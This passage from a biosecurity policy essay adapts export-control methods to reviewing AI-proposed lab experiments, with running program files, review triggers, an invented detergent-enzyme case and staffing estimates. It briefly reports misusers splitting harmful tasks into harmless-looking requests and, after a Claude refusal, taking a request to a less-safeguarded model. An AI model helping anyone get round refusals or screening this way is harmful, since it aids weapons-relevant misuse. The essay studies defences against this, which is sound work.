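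Each stage can involve an export. If a customer sends unlisted samples abroad, a catch-all clause may apply. The data may count as controlled technology, and staff who help design the experiment may be giving technical assistance. But Brockmann and colleagues find that the rules fit poorly. Most of what a cloud lab produces is at readiness levels 1 to 3, so the exemption for basic research could cover it, and running experiments for a customer doesn't clearly match the definition of technical assistance. They recommend that governments explain the existing rules to cloud labs and that the Australia Group discuss how licensing should apply. *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears* (Dress, 2025) reports that a researcher went further, telling a Commerce Department advisory committee that export controls on cloud labs and robotics could help.

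*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) instead proposes controlling access to AI tools that design proteins. Universities and companies would vouch for their researchers, and the tool's operator would screen the designs and watch for activity that didn't fit the declared research. The proposal draws mainly on the anti-money-laundering rules for banks. It cites export control as a case where the government sets the rules and institutions do the daily checking.

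Two other proposals concern AI research itself. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) cite export controls as a precedent for letting research institutions veto military uses of their work. They credit the controls with delaying China's advanced chips and slowing the spread of encryption, but offer little evidence for either effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the deemed-export rule as a precedent for restricting research that would make AI more capable. The rule shows that a government can legally treat a conversation as an export, but it doesn't show that doing so is effective.

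All of these proposals are aimed at people, companies and governments. Applying them to a non-agentic AI that proposes experiments is an inference from the export record, and the worked examples below are invented.

### Purpose and foreseeable effect

Reviewers of experiments need something broader than a list, for the same reason export officials did. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts 63 agents on the main American list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, or about 150 with export-controlled items included. It predicts that list-based screening of DNA orders will miss AI-generated sequences that don't match any listed agent.

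A test of purpose can cover unlisted work without stopping honest researchers. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a vaccine developer's designs resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer lets the work continue because the resemblance fits the declared purpose. If the user had claimed to be analyzing mitochondrial genomes, the reviewer would look more closely at the same designs. Export officials similarly check whether an item suits its stated use.

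Finding out the real purpose is much harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for biological research that could have supported weapons. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes the biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz, who said that nobody could tell from the five cases whether the work was connected to a state weapons program. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, institution and funding, and any other evidence of a program in that country. Licensing officials collect much the same facts about an end user.

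When an AI chooses the experiments, there may be no harmful purpose to find. The catch-all clauses apply when an item is or may be "intended" for a weapon, so somebody has to intend that use. A non-agentic AI has no intentions, and its user may not foresee where the experiments lead. Suppose a laboratory asks for experiments that would explain why some batteries catch fire. The most informative experiments might also show how to make a battery burn as fiercely as possible. The laboratory's stated purpose, battery safety, would remain true throughout, so a purpose test would never apply.

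GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* raises a related concern about accidents. It predicts that AI will lead more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories to work with dangerous materials, and describes their intent as benign or ambiguous. Asking them what they intend to do would reveal very little about the danger.

A trigger for reviewing experiments would therefore have to cover likely effects as well as purpose. It would also have to consider everyone who might eventually learn the result. Suppose a sequence has a 20 percent chance of producing dangerous knowledge, and each person who has that knowledge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it. If only the applicant learns the result, the chance of misuse is 0.002 percent. If 500 people learn it, and their choices are independent, the chance is

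0.2 × (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) ≈ 1%

The applicant is equally honest in both cases, but the risk is almost 500 times as high in the second.

An effects test could easily cover too much, since someone could misuse almost any result in biology or chemistry. American law already has a rule with this problem, which prohibits US persons from providing a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out that this rule could worry researchers who test whether an AI model would help someone make such a weapon. They think the rule shouldn't apply to good-faith testing, but want the government to confirm that.

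It is probably best to use the two tests for different decisions. A likely dangerous effect would be enough to require a review, and reviewers would then consider the work's purpose and precautions when deciding whether to allow it. "Likely" would have to mean more than "possible", or reviewers would repeat the CIA's mistake with the aluminum tubes. A Scientist AI might be better suited to this judgment than a licensing official, because its guardrail estimates the probability of harm without having to guess anyone's motives.

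### Who can see the whole sequence

A cloud lab has far better records than a customs office. Brockmann and colleagues point out that its software encodes and records every action and analysis, along with all the data. UNSCOM spent years reconstructing Iraq's purchases from bank papers and shipping labels, whereas a cloud lab could list, in a few seconds, everything a customer had done.

Feldman and colleagues would use such records to compare a user's activity over time with the declared research. Weak signals would accumulate, and a person would review the case once they reached a threshold, even if no single event looked serious. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly lists checking across orders among the duties of companies that make DNA.

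But someone can divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, and even when the user is honest, no single company is likely to see all the work. The table shows what each organization would probably know, inferred from how these services work.

| Organization | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The user's questions and the experiments the AI proposed | Whether anyone ran them, and what happened |
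| Cloud lab | The instructions, the data and later changes | Why the user wanted the experiment, and work done elsewhere |
| Supplier of materials | The orders and the delivery address | The experiments and their results |
| University or employer | The researcher, the funding and the stated project | Most of the individual experiments |

These organizations may also be in different countries. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* notes that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one jurisdiction and have robots run it in another. Trade has a similar problem, but the banks, insurers and shippers involved keep their own records. If a laboratory runs an experiment on its own equipment, using advice from a model on its own computers, there may be no records outside the building.

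An organization that sees more activity also sees more innocent work. In one 30-day search for activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts, according to Gounder. Most were ordinary civilian science. Banks, cloud labs and AI companies also have a legitimate duty to protect their customers' secrets, so they can't pool everything they know.

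Visibility still carries over best. A laboratory that reviewed only its own records, which it needs no permission to review, would often know more about a sequence than any official knew about Iraq's furnaces.

### Acting before the result is known

A government has several chances to stop a shipment. It can refuse the license, hold the goods at the border or remove them from a ship already on its way, as happened with the BBC China. A reviewer has fewer chances to stop an experiment because its product is knowledge. Many cloud labs send data to the customer in near-real time, so the customer may already have the answer by the time a reviewer becomes worried.

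The review therefore has to come before the decisive step. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. AutoDNA first tests its instrument instructions in a simulation, which can catch mistakes such as measuring before the sample is in the machine, but wouldn't catch a dangerous experiment whose instructions are correct. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou calls for screening proposed experiments "before they are conducted".

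Sahoo and colleagues make the same point about the ethics boards that review research on human subjects. The boards can change or stop a study before anyone has committed money or recruited volunteers, but they cannot control how others use the published findings.

Their argument also contains an objection to reviewing experiments at all. They claim that successful controls apply at points of decision and leave the production of knowledge alone, so that governments restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. Refusing an experiment deliberately prevents knowledge from being produced, which is a serious loss, especially when the fear behind the refusal is mistaken, because nobody will find out that it was. But the distinction is less clear than they suggest, since an ethics board that refuses a cruel study also prevents people from learning what it would have found. An experiment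 is also a physical act, and laboratories already need permission for many such acts.

It is harder to identify the decisive step. British officials had a similar difficulty with the Indian research projects. An AI that seeks information makes the problem worse because it favors the experiments whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

Suppose an AI has three theories, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and each predicts a different outcome with certainty. Only the third outcome would be dangerous to know. Under the information-gain formula, it is also the most informative because it is the least expected. It provides log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, compared with 0.7 bits for the most likely outcome. A reviewer has to decide whether to allow the experiment while the probability of the dangerous outcome is still 10 percent, because certainty would require running it.

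The same system offers a partial solution. To calculate the expected gain, it has to work out which results each theory predicts, so a reviewer could check in advance whether any of those results would be dangerous. This wouldn't help with a result that none of the theories predicted.

A cloud lab could also create something like a border by running the experiment and withholding the data until someone had reviewed it. Feldman and colleagues propose a similar freeze for suspicious protein designs. The approach would work only if the lab kept the data secure, and Brockmann and colleagues warn that cyberattacks could target this kind of data. Withholding data also would not stop a scientist standing next to the instrument from seeing the result.

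### What a laboratory doesn't know

Officials often learn about front companies from intelligence agencies, but a laboratory has no such source. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that catch-all controls depend on either government intelligence or what the cloud lab finds out for itself. They also think a lab would see few red flags beyond the use of listed materials. Stewart writes that, in his experience, British exporters rarely know that an export is meant for weapons and only occasionally suspect it.

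Governments could tell laboratories which customers worry them, as they tell exporters. In the United States, cloud labs have reported that working with the authorities helped them improve their checks on customers and experiments. Companies can also report what they know to governments, as catch-all rules require exporters to do. Anthropic says that it shared intelligence from its misuse cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

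The United States has already used an inform notice on an AI company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The department ended the restriction on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

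Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies, but usually about particular customers. It calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. An essay in the Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a person abroad.

The episode shows that a government can act within a day, but it is a poor model for reviewing experiments. A useful notice would identify a user, an institution or a type of project for the laboratory to examine. The laboratory would also need to know who its users were, or it would face the same choice as Anthropic between serving everyone and no one.

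Notices would still miss some dangerous customers, such as a new front company that the intelligence agencies haven't found, or an honest team whose AI is leading it toward dangerous work. For the honest team, the most useful outside information would probably be scientific, such as what other groups have found and how close a result is to something harmful. A laboratory can get much of that from independent experts without access to secrets.

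### Weeks and hours

A typical British license application takes almost four weeks. Suppose an automated laboratory runs 50 six-hour experiments in sequence. The work would take twelve and a half days without review, and almost four years with a four-week review before every experiment.

AI companies already have a milder version of this problem. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that they test new models for dangerous biological knowledge, often with help from foreign experts. Under the deemed-export rule, the companies may need a license to share certain results with those experts. A license can take a month or more, but competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. Some may respond by using only American testers or by testing less, so a rule against spreading weapons knowledge could make it harder to detect such knowledge in a model.

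They recommend faster reviews with guaranteed response times, and narrow exemptions for approved organizations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They also point to licenses that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. For a sequence of experiments, reviewers could similarly approve a range in advance and let the AI choose freely within it. The more freedom the AI had, the more the sequence could drift unnoticed, so a fast sequence would need limits on its results as well as its methods.

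The number of proposals may be as much of a problem as the speed. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says the boards that review research on people and animals may have to handle many more proposals once AI starts writing them. Overloaded reviewers make mistakes, as Germany's export office did in the 1980s. One remedy is to stop reviewing work that doesn't need it. A draft policy in the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend American biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards while removing requirements for low-risk research.

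Automated laboratories also still need people to step in. At AutoDNA, people prepared the reagents, restocked supplies and fixed some equipment failures. One of its developers told *Nature* that the laboratory would need steps at which a person authorizes the work, and a way to pause experiments in progress. It would be convenient to check where a sequence is going when someone has to enter the room anyway, though these visits will become rarer as the robots improve.

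### Refusals with and without legal force

A company that ships goods after the government refuses a license commits a crime, but a user whose request is refused by an AI company or a cloud lab can usually ask another one. In one of Anthropic's cases, according to Gounder, a group sent its request to a different model with weaker safeguards after Claude refused. Anthropic didn't say whether that model answered. No American law had required Anthropic to look for such requests.

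Alternatives are easy to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Another study it cites rated 23 percent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Anyone can run an open-source tool on their own computer, where its developer can't see or refuse requests. Feldman and colleagues accept that their system can't work for such tools.

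Sahoo and colleagues think the solution is a binding veto, and illustrate it with a simple model. If n organizations share responsibility for stopping a project, and each has a 95 percent chance of coordinating with the next, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

0.95ⁿ⁻¹ / n

This is about 13 percent with six organizations. It is 100 percent with a binding veto, but only because that is an assumption of the model. The model also leaves out users who take their work elsewhere, as Iraq did when its usual suppliers began to require licenses.

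A refusal is more likely to matter where there are few alternatives. Brockmann and colleagues found that there were still few cloud labs, and that one major provider belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The consortium's members follow a common procedure for screening customers and orders, and provide up to 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity for making gene-length DNA. A user refused by one AI model can try another in minutes, but would have more trouble finding another laboratory. This suggests placing the strictest checks where a proposal becomes a physical experiment. King recommends compatible measures, including requiring a human to authorize high-risk experiments and limiting what an AI can buy or synthesize by itself.

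Even there, the remaining suppliers could undermine the checks. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many DNA manufacturers, particularly in poorer countries, have no legal duty to screen their orders.

Feldman and colleagues propose a shared registry of users excluded for misuse, which AI providers could consult so that one provider's refusal is harder to escape. The Belfer Center recommends requiring DNA suppliers to report customers who fail a legitimacy check. Both ideas resemble denial sharing, but a shared exclusion can be much harsher. Australia Group members only have to consult one another about a refusal, and can still approve the export. If every AI provider automatically adopted the others' exclusions, one mistake would be enough to shut an honest scientist out of all of them.

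Suppose five providers each wrongly exclude 1 percent of honest users, their mistakes are independent, and each provider adopts the others' exclusions. A scientist who uses all five then has about a 4.9 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of losing access to all of them. Without sharing, the chance is negligible. Feldman and colleagues require a person to review each case before a provider suspends anyone, but leave the appeals process to the providers. The export-control version seems better for experiments, because the second laboratory would have to ask why the first one refused and then decide for itself.

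## What would program-level review of AI-proposed experiments look like?

Program-level review judges a whole series of experiments by its purpose and combined effect. It depends on records from the beginning, because a second laboratory can ask why the first one refused only if the first one kept a record. No laboratory or government appears to run such a review for AI-proposed experiments, so the procedure described here is a design. Most of its parts come from export control, and a few come from biology, where the United States rewrote two sets of rules in 2026.

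Each research program would have one running file of every experiment the AI proposes. A reviewer would check whether each new experiment, and the file as a whole, fits the program's stated aim. Well-understood work would get quick approval. Certain warning signs would send the file to a person, who could ask questions, pause the work or refuse an experiment, and who would have to give reasons.

### What American rules already require

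In July 2026 the White House replaced its list-based policies on risky biological research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers experiments on any biological agent if they have a substantial risk of changing it in one of seven dangerous ways and could have serious consequences for society. Federal agencies may not fund such experiments. They may fund work that only might have these results, but it must be reviewed first.

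A researcher who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project could require review. If it could, the researcher and a group of at least five experts at the same institution weigh its risks and benefits. A single federal body then reviews their assessment and advises the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable. Each year, it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers answered no. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their expert groups.

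Researchers must also keep evaluating the work after it starts. If a project may now meet the policy's definition of dangerous, they must stop immediately and tell their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognize and report this can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This is already a kind of program-level review, since approval of the original plan doesn't cover what the work later becomes. But it relies heavily on researchers judging their own projects, and the policy doesn't ask them to record how each result led to the next experiment.

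An AI review could borrow the policy's rough standard of likelihood, which has no numerical threshold. An outcome counts if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would call it technically possible yet highly unlikely.

The ban doesn't cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. But the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent that came out of such research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration didn't prohibit funding for biology that uses AI, and will have an interagency group monitor it.

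Microbiologists object that the definitions are too broad. Their American professional society, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, said shutting down these categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. The article that quotes him, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), also reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025 under an earlier presidential order. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A broad trigger can be tolerable if reviewers clear harmless cases quickly, but these projects have waited for a year or more.

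The other change concerns synthetic DNA, which laboratories order by sending a company the sequence they want. A policy of November 5, 2026 requires anyone spending federal life-science money to buy from approved suppliers, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that approved suppliers must have every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, checked by a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers also have to carry out checks on their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers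 mainly vouched for themselves under the previous framework.

This is still item-level review. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), warned that someone could split an order among several suppliers. Federal authorities such as the FBI will receive reports of flagged orders, but records of unflagged orders will presumably stay with the supplier. Those records could help investigators reconstruct a pattern later, as UNSCOM did in Iraq.

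The DNA policy also covers only federally funded buyers. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier, and bipartisan bills on screening are pending in both chambers. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

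### The running file

The file covers a research program rather than a single person or experiment. It opens with the program's stated aim, the people involved, the funding source and the intended recipients of the results. Each experiment the AI proposes then gets an entry with the reason for it, the decision, and the result if the laboratory ran it. Rejected proposals stay in the file because they may show where the AI's proposals were leading. Earlier US health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, similarly recommended that everyone involved in transferring potentially dangerous DNA sequences keep records of each transfer.

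Somebody has to decide where one program ends and the next begins, or a laboratory could open a new file whenever the old one started to look odd. A simple rule would be to link two files whenever one uses the other's results, and to review linked files together. A cloud lab could link files automatically for work on its own premises, but linking them across companies would be much harder.

The aim is useful only if it clearly excludes some experiments. "Find a coating that keeps a ship's hull free of rust for ten years in warm seawater" excludes much of what a metals laboratory might do, while "Learn more about corrosion" excludes hardly any of it. Aims change in most good research, so the laboratory should be free to add a new aim, with a date and a reason, as long as the old one stays in the file. The July policy similarly requires researchers to tell their funding agency if their aims,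 key staff or institutions change.

### Two tests and four triggers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's two tests of fit are easy to adapt to AI-proposed experiments. The reviewer asks whether the experiment's result would help achieve the aim, and whether the aim makes sense for this laboratory, given its staff, equipment and customers.

Reviewers would ask both questions about each new proposal and then about the whole file, because a file, like the order for forty embroidery machines, can fail as a whole even if every entry passes. It helps to ask what a stranger could do with all the results in the file but not with only those the aim requires.

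Software could make the first pass. A person would have to review the file in any of these situations:

| Trigger | Export-control precedent | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| It knows that a result would be dangerous or that someone plans to misuse it | The exporter's duty when it knows of a weapons use | Stops the experiment and refers the file |
| It has a suspicion that it can't explain away | Red flags and the British suspicion test | Asks questions, and waits if the answers don't remove the doubt |
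| A government, funder or other laboratory warns it | The inform notice | Refers the file even if it sees nothing wrong |
| A forecast puts the chance of harm above a threshold | None | Refers the file before running the experiment |

The forecast is mainly for honest teams, which the other triggers could easily miss. A non-agentic AI such as Scientist AI could produce it if the question included the whole file.

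The forecast should also measure the rise in risk since a person last reviewed the file, not since the previous experiment. In the earlier example, each step multiplied the odds of harm by 1.2, and the limit was 1.25. Under this rule, a person would review the second experiment before it ran, because the odds would have risen by a factor of 1.44.

The AI should provide only the estimate. A person has to decide which outcomes count as harm, how much risk the possible benefit justifies, whether the laboratory's explanation is believable, and whether to refuse. A person also has to be accountable for a refusal, because a predictor can't be. The file should include every forecast with the exact question that produced it. Otherwise a laboratory could reword the question until the estimate fell below the threshold.

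### Quick approval, refusals and appeals

Most experiments shouldn't have to wait for a committee. American biosafety committees currently can't let one member approve research on behalf of the rest. The NIH, the main American funder of medical research, proposes to allow this for certain classes of low-risk work, such as research with well-characterized cell lines (NIH 2026). The proposal is still a draft, and the public comment period ended in October.

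In an automated laboratory, a reviewer could approve a range of experiments in advance, and software could then clear each one within seconds. The cleared experiments would still go into the file and count toward the forecast. Otherwise, a sequence made up entirely of well-understood steps would never be reviewed as a whole.

A laboratory that refused an experiment because of possible harm would notify other laboratories and AI developers, giving the applicant's identity, the stated aim and, in general terms, the reason for refusal. The notice wouldn't bind its recipients. The EU's test for an "essentially identical transaction" would be nearly useless for recognizing repeat requests, because an applicant can quickly reword an experiment. Notices could lapse after three years unless the sender renewed them, which would be more lenient than the EU's system, where refusals don't lapse.

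Applicants would get written reasons within a few days and could appeal to someone who took no part in the decision, as British exporters can. The July policy does not provide for appeals against the federal body's recommendation.

Giving reasons for a decision can be risky, because a full explanation of why a result is dangerous may help someone misuse it. Export officials have a similar problem when their reasons include intelligence about a buyer. The applicant could receive a short version of the reasons, and the person hearing the appeal could read the full one. Some honest researchers will find this unsatisfying, but they will still learn what sort of evidence might change the decision.

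### Who would do what

No single organization sees enough to do all of this, so the duties have to follow the information.

| Organization | Duties |
|---|---|
| AI developer | Records what the AI proposed and why, runs the forecasts, and gives both to the laboratory |
| Laboratory | Keeps the file, applies the tests of fit, asks the first questions and pauses experiments |
| Funder | Makes the file a condition of the money, pays for independent reviewers and audits some of the files |
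| Government | Sends warnings, sets minimum standards, protects laboratories that share refusals in good faith, and provides a final appeal |

Starting with the funders would be easiest, because both American policies of 2026 already work through federal money. That would leave out laboratories that take no federal money, and only a law could make them join. A laboratory that runs its own model would also take on the developer's duties, so nobody outside the laboratory would have a second set of records to compare with the laboratory's.

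A cloud lab earns money from the experiments it runs, so it has a reason to accept weak explanations. It can apply the first checks itself, but the people who review flagged files should work for someone else.

### Twelve experiments on a detergent enzyme

In this invented case, a company asks an AI to improve an enzyme that digests protein stains such as egg. The stated aim is an enzyme that removes these stains in a 20°C wash and still works after six months in the bottle. The AI proposes twelve experiments over a month.

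| Experiments | What they measure | Does the aim require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | Stain removal at 20°C by the old enzyme and by new variants | Yes |
| 3, 11 | How well the variants last in the bottle | Yes |
| 5, 8 | The effect of hard water and of other detergent ingredients | Yes |
| 9, 12 | Full washes of stained cloth | Yes |
| 4, 7, 10 | How the variants break down a protein found in human skin, at 37°C | No |

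Experiment 4 tests whether the best variants affect the skin protein at all. Experiment 7 repeats the test on newer variants with longer contact, and experiment 10 identifies which variant breaks the protein down fastest.

A reviewer who saw only experiment 4 would probably approve it, and would be right to, because the materials are ordinary and a detergent company ought to know what its product does to people's hands. Experiments 7 and 10 look just as reasonable when each is reviewed alone, perhaps by different people, and all twelve experiments pass when reviewed this way.

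In the running file, three experiments, a quarter of the total, measure something the aim doesn't require, and do so at body temperature although the aim concerns a cold wash. They begin by testing whether the enzyme attacks skin protein and go on to test which variant does so best. If the rule were to ask about the second unexplained measurement, the reviewer would question the company at experiment 7, before experiment 10 had ranked the variants. The reviewer shouldn't treat the three tests as separate clues, though, because they probably all have the same explanation.

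Several innocent reasons are possible, and each can be checked:

- The company may want a product that doesn't irritate skin. In that case it should have dropped the harshest variants, and the file records which variants went on to the next experiment.
- The AI may have used the skin protein to learn how the enzyme works. Its records should then show, before each test, that it expected the result to separate theories that also disagree about stain removal.
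- The company may be developing a second product, such as an enzyme for cleaning wounds. It could show a budget or a contract, and it should add the aim to the file.
- The laboratory may run the skin test on every enzyme out of habit, in which case the test will appear in its other files too.

The first explanation is the most likely, and a short message from the company might settle the question. The ranking in experiment 10 doesn't count against the company, because finding the gentlest variant requires the same measurement as finding the harshest. How the company uses the ranking is much more informative.

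If the company had kept the harshest variants and could give no other reason for doing so, the reviewer would pause the skin tests and let the work on stains continue. Even then, the worst likely outcome is a detergent that irritates people's hands, so the forecast of serious harm should stay low and the reviewer would have no good grounds for refusing the whole program.

### How many files would people have to read?

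Hazardous programs, like weapons buyers, are presumably rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose 10 of 100,000 research programs are hazardous. An automatic screen flags 90 percent of the hazardous programs and 1 percent of the rest. A second, independent stage keeps the flag on 90 percent of the hazardous programs it receives and 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous programs | Harmless programs | Share that are hazardous |
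|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| After the screen | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | about 8 | about 50 | 14% |

These rates are invented, but they allow a rough staffing estimate. If the second stage takes four hours a file, a full review of each remaining file takes forty, and a reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for this work, the second stage needs about three people and the full reviews about two. Employing five specialists to review 100,000 programs seems affordable.

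That estimate assumes that the screen makes its 1 percent of mistakes once per program. If it instead wrongly flags 1 percent of experiments, and each program has 50 of them, the chance that a harmless program gets at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The second stage would then receive about 39,500 harmless files and need more than 100 reviewers. The real number would be lower because an odd program stays odd from one experiment to the next, so the alarms would overlap. But a screen that runs before every experiment still needs a much lower false-alarm rate per run, about 0.02 percent, to produce only 1,000 false alarms overall.

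A lower threshold catches more hazardous programs, but it can require much more reviewer time. If the screen could catch 99 percent of hazardous programs by flagging 5 percent of the harmless ones, the second stage would receive about 4,000 more files, and about 200 more would go on to a full review. The extra work would take about 24,000 hours, or sixteen more reviewers, and would find less than one additional hazardous program. That effort would be easily justified if the hazard were a pandemic but absurd if it were an irritating detergent, so the threshold should depend on how serious the harm could be.

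The second stage also has to bring in new evidence. If its reviewers saw the screen's score first and mostly trusted it, they might keep half of the false alarms instead of 5 percent, which would leave 500 harmless programs for full review. They should therefore form a view from the file and the laboratory's answers before they see the score. Even if they keep only 5 percent of the false alarms, six out of seven programs still flagged after both stages are harmless, which is a strong argument against refusing work automatically.

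Even a modest version would be hard to fund and staff. Esvelt expects the new DNA policy to give biosafety officers much more work, 王 reports, and the Stanford biologist Drew Endy isn't sure that NIST will get the funds to do its part.

Two of the ten hazardous programs would get through, one at each stage. Random audits would be a poor way to find the one the screen missed. If auditors examined a quarter of the unflagged programs, the highest share the July policy allows for its own audits, they would read almost 25,000 files and have a 25 percent chance of including the hazardous program. Audits can still discourage false statements, but they can't show how often the screen fails.

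### What a trial should measure

A trial therefore has to create its own test hazards. The organizers could collect completed research programs that experts agree were harmless and add a sequence of test experiments to some of them. Each sequence would move gradually toward a safe stand-in for a dangerous result, such as an enzyme that digests a particular food dye. Reviewers would know which kinds of result to treat as dangerous, but not which programs led to one. They would see half of the programs, chosen at random, one experiment at a time, and the other half as running files.

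The most important comparison is how many test sequences each method catches before the decisive experiment. Catching one afterward should count as a miss, because by then the laboratory has the result. The organizers should also record false alarms, the hours spent on each file, and how often two reviewers independently reach the same decision. Giving some of the odd-looking files a true and innocent explanation would show whether reviewers accept it.

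The trial would have to be fairly large. With 100 test sequences for each method, an observed catch rate of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the reviewers wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 harmless files, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. For 100,000 programs, that means 500 to 1,800 false alarms, so the organizers wouldn't know whether the second stage needed one or two reviewers, or five.

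Forecasts of harm are harder to test. If an AI gives each of 1,000 programs a 2 percent chance of causing harm, about 20 will cause harm if its forecasts are accurate, but nobody will have that many harmful programs to count. The trial can instead check the AI's forecasts of ordinary events, such as whether the next experiment will give a particular result. This would help identify AIs that are poor choices for forecasting harm, although an AI that did well could still be wrong about rare events.

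DNA screening offers a model for measuring the benefits of review alongside its burdens. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that include having 90 percent of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Another goal is to keep genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. A trial of program-level review should likewise report how long honest laboratories waited and how many experiments they dropped. Laboratories may also stop proposing certain experiments because they expect trouble. The organizers could estimate this effect only in a later trial on live programs, by comparing proposals from laboratories with and without the review.

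Monrad and colleagues also want to keep bad actors from working out which suppliers might let an order through. For the same reason, the organizers should publish the overall results but give each laboratory its own score in private.

The catch rate will probably be higher in a trial than in real use, because the organizers can only plant the kinds of drift they have thought of. The test would be harder and the result more believable if one team wrote the test sequences and another tuned the screen, with no contact between them.
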